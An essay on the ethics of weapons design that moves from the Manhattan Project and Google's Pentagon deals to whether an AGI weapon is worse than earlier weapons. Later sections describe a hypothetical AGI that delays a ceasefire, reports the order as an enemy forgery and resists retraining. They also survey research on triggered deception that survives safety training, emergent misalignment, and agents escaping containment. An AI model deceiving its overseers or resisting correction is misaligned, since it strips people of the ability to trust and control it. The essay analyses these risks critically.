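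He starts from the principle that harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. Giving people a new means to harm, such as a weapon, needs the same justification. A weapon's designer can never have good reason to believe that the justification holds, because she can't know who will use her design, where, or when.

This last step makes designing a weapon very different from manufacturing one. Forge thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. But people can use a design to build more tanks at other times and places, and the Soviet Union used T-34s to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Similarly, German death squads in the Soviet Union shot at least a million innocent people with a carbine that Paul Mauser designed in 1898.

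Forge doesn't blame Mauser for those massacres. In his view, every designer is responsible for providing a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to expect armies to use her weapon in that conflict.

Galliott objects that this reasoning would condemn car designers, since cars kill people too. Forge replies that a designer is always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what she designs it to do. A terrorist can kill with a truck, but its primary purpose is to haul goods, whereas a rifle's is to kill. Even when a rifle only frightens an attacker away, it does so because it could kill him.

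That answers the objection about cars, but Forge's argument still has a gap. His principle compares total harms, but he bases his conclusion on the impossibility of designing a weapon with only good uses. A weapon with some terrible uses could still prevent more harm than it causes. The T-34 probably did, since it helped defeat an invasion that killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, while the fighting in Hungary killed about 3,000 people.

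Forge could reply that this is hindsight. The T-34's designers worked for Stalin in the late 1930s, and in 1939 his army invaded Poland and Finland. They had little reason to expect that their tank would do more good than harm. So Forge's argument is quite strong against designing weapons for a dictator, and weaker when the likely users have a decent record and the weapon would be hard for others to copy.

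### The defence from just war

According to just war theory, a state may fight for a just cause, such as repelling an invasion, if war is a last resort and the expected harm is proportionate. An army can't repel an invasion without weapons, and it would be strange to allow the defence but forbid the only means of carrying it out. So if some wars are permissible, supplying weapons for them should be too.

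The permission to make weapons has conditions, because an arms maker who supplies an aggressor can't appeal to the victim's right of self-defence. It also has to cover designers, since Forge already accepts that factories may sometimes make weapons. In *The Case Against Weapons Research*, Forge (2014) argues that defence and deterrence, the usual justifications, don't justify weapons research. An earlier paper by Forge, *The Morality of weapons research*, maintains that no weapon is inherently defensive. For example, a missile shield protects a country that has been attacked, but it also protects an aggressor from retaliation.

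But the T-34 factories could do what Forge approves of only because someone had designed the T-34. If every conscientious designer had refused, the workers would have had to build an older tank. Weapons also go out of date, and a country that stops improving its own may be unable to defend itself against one that continues. Forge is right that nobody would have the weapons if everyone agreed to a ban, but a designer has to decide what to do when no such agreement exists.

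The just-war defence therefore works for some designers. It is strongest when a threat is close, the likely users are defending themselves, and the weapon will be hard to copy or will soon be obsolete. It is much weaker for someone who sells an easily copied design to whoever will pay.

### Galliott's duty to design

Galliott and Forge agree that designers are responsible for the foreseeable uses of autonomous weapons. Galliott adds that a designer shares responsibility if the weapon kills innocent people, because she knew that its programming might be imperfect or that someone might misuse it. But unlike Forge, he concludes that responsible people should keep working on the weapons and make them safer, because a less reputable manufacturer may take over if they leave.

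He suggests a missile could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike, or an autonomous weapon could carry a map of hospitals and schools. He also thinks a ban could backfire. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a weapon of war, although police may use it. He argues that soldiers may end up shooting people they could have gassed. A ban on autonomous weapons would also prevent armies from using them against an enemy's autonomous weapons.

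The man with the long object would certainly be better off if an engineer trained the drone to recognise surrender. But, as with Arkin's governor, this is a much better argument for adding the safeguard than for making the drone autonomous.

Galliott goes further and suggests that it could be wrong for a designer to refuse a task that everyone else has approved and requires of her. This is hard to accept, because many democracies let conscientious objectors refuse to fight even when the public supports the war, and it would be odd to give engineers less freedom than conscripts. Public support can also be mistaken. Under the just-war defence, a designer may do the work, but Galliott would need a further argument to show that she must.

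### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who thinks a weapon should not exist may still agree to build it because someone equally good would take the job if she refused. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He discusses a scientist who wishes his country would not research chemical weapons but expects another applicant to fill the post. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas-chamber attendant could say the same, and few of us would take it seriously from them. But the excuse is hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences.

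A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did it. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, doubts that this helps, because a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would take the job. If every qualified scientist took such a job whenever another would otherwise take it, the country would get the same weapons.

Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicant might never have chosen. His refusal could make the work slightly less respectable, and a few refusals may encourage more, which Glover calls a spiral. He could also campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits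 that these effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer might do more good by accepting.

The excuse also assumes that the employer will certainly find an equally good replacement. Suppose an engineer would contribute 10 units of progress in a year, her replacement would contribute 8, and there is a 90% chance that the employer can find one. Her refusal then reduces the project's progress by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 units on average, more than a quarter of what she would have contributed. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, adds that a replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, so a refusal sets off a chain of moves. If the replacement comes from another weapons laboratory, that laboratory loses progress too. If he comes from cancer research, her refusal slows that research, an effect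 she may not have considered.

An engineer's replacement can also do more harm than she would have. If she is the only one who would have recalibrated the drone for a town, her refusal could get farmers killed. This is the best version of Galliott's case for staying, but it holds only if she has real influence over the design.

In a team of a thousand, she might say instead that her share is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, he has plainly harmed someone. But if each takes a single bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of one bean, and all of them still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to one lunch. By the same reasoning, a thousand engineers can't each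 be responsible for nothing if their weapon does serious harm.

Some people would refuse to make weapons even if refusing changed nothing. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come to dominate the world, but not through him. Glover thinks following the principle can be self-indulgent. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks refusing would be the wrong decision, but he would admire a visitor who couldn't bring himself to shoot.

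But a weapons engineer is rarely in that position. If someone else would do the same work, she saves nobody by accepting, so even a slight preference for keeping out of it is enough reason to refuse. Taking the money may also be unfair if other people have given up salaries to refuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, points out that unfairness may be bad even when it places no extra burden on anyone.

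Glover also doubts that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing it. This is a problem for Forge, who thinks a designer is not to blame for harm she fails to prevent. If Glover is right, refusing to design a weapon can be wrong when the weapon would have saved many people.

### Leaving the bomb project

Forge became interested in weapons research because of the atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Many scientists who joined the American project believed that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one.

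Forge's principle can be written as a rough test for their decision. Let q be the probability that Germany would get the bomb, D the harm that an Allied bomb would then prevent, and H the harm that the Allied bomb would do in other ways, including any later copies. Building the bomb prevents more harm than it causes if q × D > H, or

q > H/D.

If D were ten times H, the scientists would need at least a 10% chance of a German bomb to justify building their own. In 1942 it was reasonable to fear that the chance was that high. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, so q was close to zero and this justification no longer held.

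Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. He wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1985 that many of his colleagues had been curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb.

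His departure had little effect on the bomb, which was ready the following summer, or on his colleagues, because he had agreed to tell them he was leaving for personal reasons. But he switched to medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. His departure did have the kind of side effects Glover describes, but they took decades.

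Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered. The project's new justification was to end the war with Japan without an invasion. Perhaps that was a good reason, but it was a reason to use the bomb, and many of the scientists had joined to stop anyone from using one. They needed to consider the new reason afresh, but by then they had worked on the weapon for several years and it was almost finished.

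In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race, and that the American monopoly would last only a few years.

A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had helped Soviet spies steal.

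The scientists had the most influence at the start, when the government needed them and the German threat seemed real. By the time that threat disappeared, the government could finish the bomb without Rotblat and ignore Franck. Someone who joins a weapons project because of an emergency should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave. She may have to leave before she is sure she should, if her departure is to make a difference.

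### Which weapons states have banned

The atomic bomb is an extreme case. Other weapons differ from it in ways that affect whether making them is justified. The ratings below are rough, and each class includes very different weapons.

| Weapon | Discrimination | Scale | Suffering | Control after release | Ease of copying | Deterrent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Very poor near cities | Up to millions of deaths | Burns, radiation sickness | Fallout drifts | Hard | Very high |
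| Biological | Very poor | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Severe disease | None if contagious | Moderate, getting easier | Uncertain |
| Chemical | Poor | Up to thousands per attack | Choking, blisters, convulsions | Depends on the wind | Moderate | Some |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Very poor | Small per mine, large over decades | Lost limbs | Almost none | Very easy | Local |
| Precision munitions | Good if the target is correct | Usually small per strike | Similar to other explosives | Some can be redirected | Moderate, getting easier | Moderate |

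States banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, biological weapons altogether in 1972, and chemical weapons altogether in 1993. Gas caused roughly 1% of military deaths in the First World War, far fewer than artillery, which remained legal, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the chemical ban. Gas was unusually cruel, and it was less useful against soldiers with masks. Biological weapons could infect the army that released them. Landmines kept killing civilians long after wars had ended, and many armies decided they could do without mines.

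Nuclear weapons are at least as indiscriminate as the banned weapons, cause at least as much suffering, and can do more immediate harm. A 2017 treaty prohibits them, but no nuclear-armed country has joined, mainly because these countries rely on the weapons for deterrence. Successful bans therefore seem to have required both a feature that people found intolerable and a weapon that powerful armies could manage without. This pattern is based on only a handful of cases, and even the successful bans have sometimes failed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, and Syria used nerve gas on its own people.

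No treaty bans precision munitions as a class, and a bomb that hits the right building usually harms fewer people nearby than a dozen that miss. Forge would still object to designing them, because anyone can aim one at a hospital. But if a government is going to attack the building anyway, and the new bomb doesn't make it attack more often, the designer has reduced the harm.

### Google's pledge and its workers

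AI companies have faced the same decision about whether to take military work. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and some resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out some weapons work. But it still planned to help the military with work such as search and rescue, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

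Google's *AI Principles* excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. This is close to Forge's test of primary purpose and has the same limitation when applied to a general-purpose model. A language model that helps to write emails isn't designed to kill, even if an officer later uses it to choose targets. Forge's objection would clearly apply to a version retrained as a weapon, but it is less clear whether it applies to the original.

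Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made stronger promises. Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, describes them in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018, DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

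Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, its post announcing the change, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. That resembles the reason for starting the atomic bomb project, which was the fear that Germany was building a bomb. But a general fear of falling behind is much harder to disprove, so this reason may never stop applying.

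In April 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 600 employees had asked Google that same day to refuse. In a letter quoted in Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026), they argued that Google could guarantee it would not become associated with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only by rejecting all classified work, because such uses might otherwise occur without its knowledge. According to The Decoder, the contract said the models were not intended for either use without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A lawyer told the outlet that the wording about intended uses had no legal force.

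Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* cautions that nobody has established that Google's models select targets on their own.

Turner left in June, after drafting 25 pages of alternative contract terms and trying to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. He argues that when people sign a pledge and stay silent as their company breaks it, everyone learns to discount the next pledge, which is a downward spiral in Glover's sense. Dean later left Google too, but Turner acknowledges in his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), that no public information links Dean's departure to the deal.

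Two more researchers resigned in October for different reasons, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Andreas Kirsch thought that the models were not robust enough and that Google's oversight was inadequate, so better engineering and a stricter contract might have satisfied him. Sofia Liguori objected to helping the American and Israeli militaries at all. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids. Her work wouldn't be wrong under Forge's argument, because she had not designed a weapon, but the Solzhenitsyn principle could still give her a reason to leave.

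Protests changed Google's decision in 2018 but not in 2026. The 2026 protests drew fewer signatures, but Google also faced more competition and a government that had just punished another supplier for refusing. Even the 2018 protests didn't keep the technology from the Pentagon. Project Maven continued without Google, and the American military now uses a Maven system from Palantir to help identify targets. Refusing did keep Google out of the work for several years, which has some value if the work was wrong.

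*The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Liguori came to think petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike. A strike would be a better answer to the excuse that someone else will do the work, since a company can replace one engineer much more easily than several hundred. But it would have to spread beyond Google. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, so seven others could have continued the work (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

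## The case that an AGI weapon is worse than earlier weapons

The researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind had worked on general-purpose models that an army might later use. The makers of an AGI weapon would instead train it mainly to defeat an enemy. Someone who accepts rifles and fighter jets could still think that is wrong. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes AGI as "the ultimate asymmetric weapon", one that exceeds even nuclear precedents.

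The case against an AGI weapon is mostly about whether its makers could control it after release, how easily others could copy it, how much harm it could do, and what its owners could do with it in their own country. Earlier weapons share some of the features behind these worries. An AGI weapon needn't be indiscriminate or cruel, which are common objections to other weapons. If it understood a battlefield better than any officer, it might kill fewer civilians than artillery does, and it might win by switching off an enemy's radar without killing anyone.

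| Feature of an AGI weapon | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could act on aims its makers did not intend | No | No, though germs spread and mutate | No, though worms spread past their targets |
| Could copy itself | No | Yes, if contagious | Yes, if it is a worm |
| Thieves could steal it as a file | Only the design | Partly, as a genetic sequence | Yes |
| Works across many kinds of attack | No | No | Only through computers |
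| Could give its owner lasting power over citizens | Very little | Very little | Some, through surveillance |

Unintended aims are the only feature not found in any of the three earlier kinds of weapon. The other features are old but more dangerous in combination. A contagious germ copies itself but can't plan, and a computer worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) can't invent a new attack once someone fixes the flaw it relied on.

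### Aims its makers did not choose

States have lost control of weapons before. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, all of them Soviet citizens. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya worm against Ukraine. It spread around the world, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and hit Russian companies too. But neither weapon had goals or could plan ways to stop doctors from treating anthrax or engineers from repairing computers, as an AGI weapon might.

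An AGI weapon might try to stop its engineers from correcting it. Suppose they train one by rewarding it for holding territory. They expect it to obey a ceasefire, but their simulated wars never include one. When a real ceasefire is ordered, obeying would mean giving up a town. A system that had learned to value territory for its own sake might delay the order, or report that it was probably an enemy forgery. It would also have a reason to prevent the engineers from retraining it, because after retraining it would hold less territory.

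The closest precedent for a weapon that turns on its owner is an army of people. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that Russia had armed and paid, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Its leader called off the mutiny within about a day, after negotiations. The Russian state had something to bargain with because Wagner's fighters needed pay and could be afraid of dying, but it's not obvious what a government could offer an AGI.

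Losing control also matters morally because of who bears the risk. Under just war theory, a state may endanger some bystanders to defend itself if the danger is proportionate. An AGI weapon that escaped its makers could endanger people in countries that had nothing to do with the war and would gain nothing from victory. Nuclear arsenals already impose this kind of risk, since fallout crosses borders and a false alarm could start a war. An AGI weapon would add to an existing wrong, if imposing such a risk is wrong. How much it would add depends on how likely its makers are to lose control, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

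### A weapon that fits on a disk

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take one terabyte, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about two hours and 13 minutes. If the owners limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving them a better chance of noticing it.

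Stealing a nuclear weapon's design achieves much less than stealing an AGI. Soviet scientists had the stolen design of the Nagasaki bomb, but they still had to produce the plutonium. Cyber weapons are a closer comparison. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, somebody had built one of them into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that the tool exploited, so computers with the update were safe from it. No single fix would stop a stolen AGI that could keep finding new flaws.

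Someone who stole an AGI weapon would still need the hardware to run it. The most capable models need racks of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. An AGI that tried to copy itself would face the same limit, since it would have to rent or hijack suitable computers for each copy. This makes an AGI weapon harder to spread than a virus, at least while the hardware is scarce. It would become easier to spread if engineers got the same ability out of smaller models, as they have repeatedly done.

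### General ability and political power

An AGI weapon could plan a bombing campaign, break into a bank and write propaganda on the same day. An army can do all of this, but it needs thousands of people with different skills. An AGI could also help a small group design other weapons, including ones the group could never have made alone.

Experts disagree about which effect would matter most. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical "phantasmal war" that would break up a society's shared sense of reality and do far more damage than bombs. The range of possible uses also makes an AGI weapon harder to ban, because it could look just like an ordinary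 data centre.

An AGI weapon poses a different danger to its owner's own citizens, because governments have so far needed people's cooperation to control a population. A government can't use a hydrogen bomb to stop a demonstration in its own capital. It can use tanks, but only if their crews are willing. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to seize power wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the troops didn't attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Surveillance has also required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180.

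An AGI could read everyone's messages and direct armed drones without secret police or soldiers. A ruler who controlled it would no longer have to worry that his soldiers might change sides or that the head of his secret police might replace him. Bad governments often fall because the people who enforce their orders stop doing so, so replacing those people with an AGI could make tyranny last much longer.

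This danger gets worse as the weapon gets more obedient. An AGI weapon that always did what its owner wanted would solve the ceasefire problem, but it would also give the owner an enforcer that never refused an order. The makers could require several officials to authorise its use, or build it to refuse some orders. Both safeguards work only as long as the ruler can't order someone to remove them.

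### Why training in deception is a special problem

An AGI weapon that never deceived anyone would probably lose to one that did. Commanders have long used decoys and false radio traffic. The law of armed conflict permits such ruses, although it forbids pretending to surrender in order to kill. So the makers would have a strong reason to train the weapon to mislead people who were trying to work out what it would do. This could make it harder to keep safe:

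1. Makers find out whether a system is safe largely by testing and questioning it.
2. A system that they train to deceive opponents learns what observers look for and how to hide it.
3. It could use this ability on its makers, and the training might make it more inclined to do so.
4. So a good test result is weaker evidence of safety for an AGI weapon than for an AGI that nobody trained to deceive.

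An AGI weapon that could deceive an enemy's intelligence service about where a division was could probably also deceive its own commander about whether the man beside the house was still holding a long object that might be a weapon. It is less certain that the weapon would be inclined to deceive its commander, since people who bluff at poker, for example, don't usually lie to their families.

The makers could try to train the weapon to deceive only the enemy. Its honesty would then depend on whether it thinks it is dealing with the enemy, and conditional deception has proved hard to remove from language models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively only when a particular trigger appeared. The deception survived all the standard methods of safety training. Training on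 examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught the models to hide it better.

Hubinger's team deliberately built in the trigger, so the experiment shows that such deception can persist but not that it will arise on its own. This limitation is less reassuring for weapons than for other AI, because a weapon's makers would also be building in a trigger deliberately.

Starace and colleagues want to classify research on deceptive AI by what the system could do, whatever its makers intend, as biosafety levels do for germs. The highest of their four levels covers systems designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm, which would include an AGI weapon. Researchers at this level would have to notify regulators and allow outside security audits, and a secret military programme would be especially reluctant to do either. From the third level up, researchers would also have to develop ways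 to detect the deception while creating it, a requirement that would be useful even inside a secret programme.

### What narrow training did to language models

Most of the evidence about inclination comes from experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. Before fine-tuning, it never gave misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

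The figure depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team chose its eight main questions because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with more questions, then trained each of 12 openly available models twice on flawed code and twice on secure code. Only two became reliably worse after the flawed code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became worse in one of the two runs. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on flawed code.

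Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked at which kinds of bad behaviour increased. They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If half of a model's answers were deceptive before training, a score of 0.4 would mean that 70% were deceptive afterwards. Deception increased in all eight models, though negligibly in one, and it increased more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B's average score was only 0.079, but it scored 0.425 on deception, which a tester who looked only at the average would have missed. Matched training on harmless answers had almost no effect, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the result.

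The study has important limits. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and other AI models judged the answers. The two newest models were the least affected overall. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.001, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached too little of the model's unusual design to have much effect.

Training a model on risky financial advice can have a similar effect to training it on flawed code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on such advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 74.6% and 79.4%, but more than 20% of the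 answers were still misaligned, so a model that scores well for honesty can still have other problems.

### From flawed code to war

These experiments show that narrow harmful training can change a model's wider behaviour in ways its trainers didn't intend, and that the change often includes deception. None of them tested how a model trained to fight a war treats its own side, so applying the results to AGI weapons takes some guesswork.

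The most important guess is about who is being deceived. In the original experiment, the model gave insecure code to a user who had asked for help. Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, and this didn't produce similar misalignment. They suggest that the model learns from the intention its answers seem to express as well as from their content. A weapon that misleads an enemy because its commander asked it to may be more like the second version, in which case its makers have less reason to fear this kind of misalignment.

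But in a lot of weapons training, the makers might not label each deception as one the commander wanted. They might simply reward the AGI for winning thousands of simulated wars. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks. An AGI that won its war games by exploiting loopholes might become misaligned too.

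Removing refusals seems less risky in this respect. Johns and colleagues counted every refusal in their military test as a failure, and an army that judged models this way would want to train refusals out. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry doing this could end up with a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. That example is in tension with the results of Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained only to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned, although they did comply with more harmful requests, which is a separate problem.

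It's also unclear whether more capable models would be more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found reliable effects only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, which is below that threshold.

Engineers may be able to prevent much of this misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models usually learned to write flawed code before they became misaligned. Stopping training before that point preserved 93% of the new skill on average, but only 75% in the worst case. Betley and colleagues had studied one model's training and doubted that stopping early would work. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five other safeguards in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The best overall was to mix in examples from general training data, chosen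 because aligned and misaligned models differed most in how well they predicted them.

Stopping training early is a less satisfactory solution for a weapon than for a coding assistant. It requires a test that detects when misalignment begins, and a model that is learning to deceive may be learning to pass such tests. An army that is losing a war may also be unwilling to give up even 7% of the model's skill.

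If the safeguards failed, the problem could spread to other systems. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on flawed code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although a person reading the numbers would have seen nothing wrong. An army that used an AGI weapon's output to train the smaller models on its drones might pass on a fault in the same way. The effect seems to occur only when the two models have the same or a very similar starting point, so using an unrelated model for the drones should help.

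In 2026, AI laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes such behaviour as having escaped the environments built to contain it. This is good evidence that skilled developers can fail to contain their own systems. But the laboratories hadn't built these agents as weapons, so their behaviour isn't evidence that weapons training makes such failures more likely.

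### Whether anyone could wrong the weapon

An AGI weapon might also be different because of what its makers would be doing to it. Nobody can wrong a rifle. But if an AGI had interests, such as an interest in not suffering or in continuing to exist, it would be a moral patient, and making it a weapon could wrong it even if it only ever killed lawful targets. The argument has three steps:

1. It is wrong to create a being with interests in order to make it kill, and perhaps be destroyed, without its consent.
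2. Training the being to want this doesn't count as getting its consent, because its makers chose what it would want.
3. So if an AGI has interests, building it as a weapon wrongs it.

Like an AGI weapon, a conscript has to kill and risk death whether he likes it or not, and many people think conscription is justified in a defensive war. But a conscript is defending a community he belongs to, he can usually go home when the war ends, and in many democracies he can refuse on grounds of conscience. The makers of an AGI weapon might offer it none of these things.

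Child soldiers are a better comparison for a weapon that wants to fight, since some commanders recruit children because they are easier to mould. Sparrow used child soldiers to ask who is to blame for what they do, but the children are also victims. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting and enlisting children under 15, and it held that a child's consent was no defence. A boy who says he loves his unit has still been seriously wronged. An AGI weapon's enthusiasm for battle might be equally poor evidence that its makers had treated it well.

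However, the boy had a family and a future before the militia took him. An AGI that wanted to fight from the beginning would have no earlier wishes for its makers to override. The philosopher Steve Petersen made a similar argument in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argued that designing robots to enjoy serving us could be permissible, because nobody chooses their original desires and the robot would be getting what it wanted.

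Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that people have bred to want to be eaten and that cheerfully recommends parts of itself to diners. They argue that an AI with the moral standing of a person should instead have enough self-respect to value its own life and enough freedom to question the purpose its makers gave it.

Most of us would condemn parents who had a child only to raise him to long for death in battle, even if he was happy and would otherwise never have existed. Part of the reason is surely that such an upbringing denies a child other things he needs. An AGI might have no other needs, which would make the reply that a willing system isn't wronged stronger for an AGI than for a child. But that reply works only if the training produced a system with no contrary interests, rather than one that had them and had learned not to mention them. Telling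 the two apart would be especially hard if the system's makers had also trained it to deceive.

The simpler reply is that no evidence shows that any AI has interests. Language models sometimes talk as if they have interests, but they learned to talk from people, who do. Bellaby says that an AI has no inherent sense of value and no direct right to life, so any value it gives itself was programmed in by somebody. That is plausible for the software in today's drones, but he asserts it more than he argues for it, and it fits badly with the other kind of machine he imagines, which could reflect on all its values and rewrite them. That machine would be a good candidate for having interests of its own, if any machine had them.

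The lack of evidence that machines have interests is only mildly reassuring, because there is no agreed test for them. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a 1% chance that an AGI weapon had interests as important as a person's, and an army ran a million copies. Since the copies are identical, probably all of them have interests or none do, so the army would be taking a 1% chance of wronging a million beings. A company that ran a million copies to do its accounts would face the same uncertainty, but doing accounts isn't obviously bad for the copies, while fighting a war might be.

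This is a reason for caution, and better evidence could make it a strong one. For now, it should count for much less than the danger to people, who certainly have interests.

### A tool like any other

Sceptics think an AGI weapon is less special than these arguments suggest. They see it as a tool that we should judge, like a tank, by what people do with it. Bellaby calls a present-day AI weapon an extension of its human operators. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* considers the comparison of AGI with a nuclear "wonder weapon" and treats AGI as more like other information technologies. Leaders feel little urgency about controlling those technologies because they have many civilian uses and do harm that is hard to see, and the paper asks why AGI would be an exception. This is a good prediction of how leaders will respond, but it doesn't show that the harm from AGI would be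 small.

The sceptics' best argument is that the dangers come from AGI in general. A civilian AGI could also have unintended aims, copy itself, be stolen or help a ruler watch his citizens. If AGI cannot be controlled, it will hardly matter whether the first one to escape was designed for war or for drug discovery. The experiments on narrow training used flawed code and bad advice, not weapons. According to *A testable framework for AI alignment*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found covert actions in six general-purpose models from several companies.

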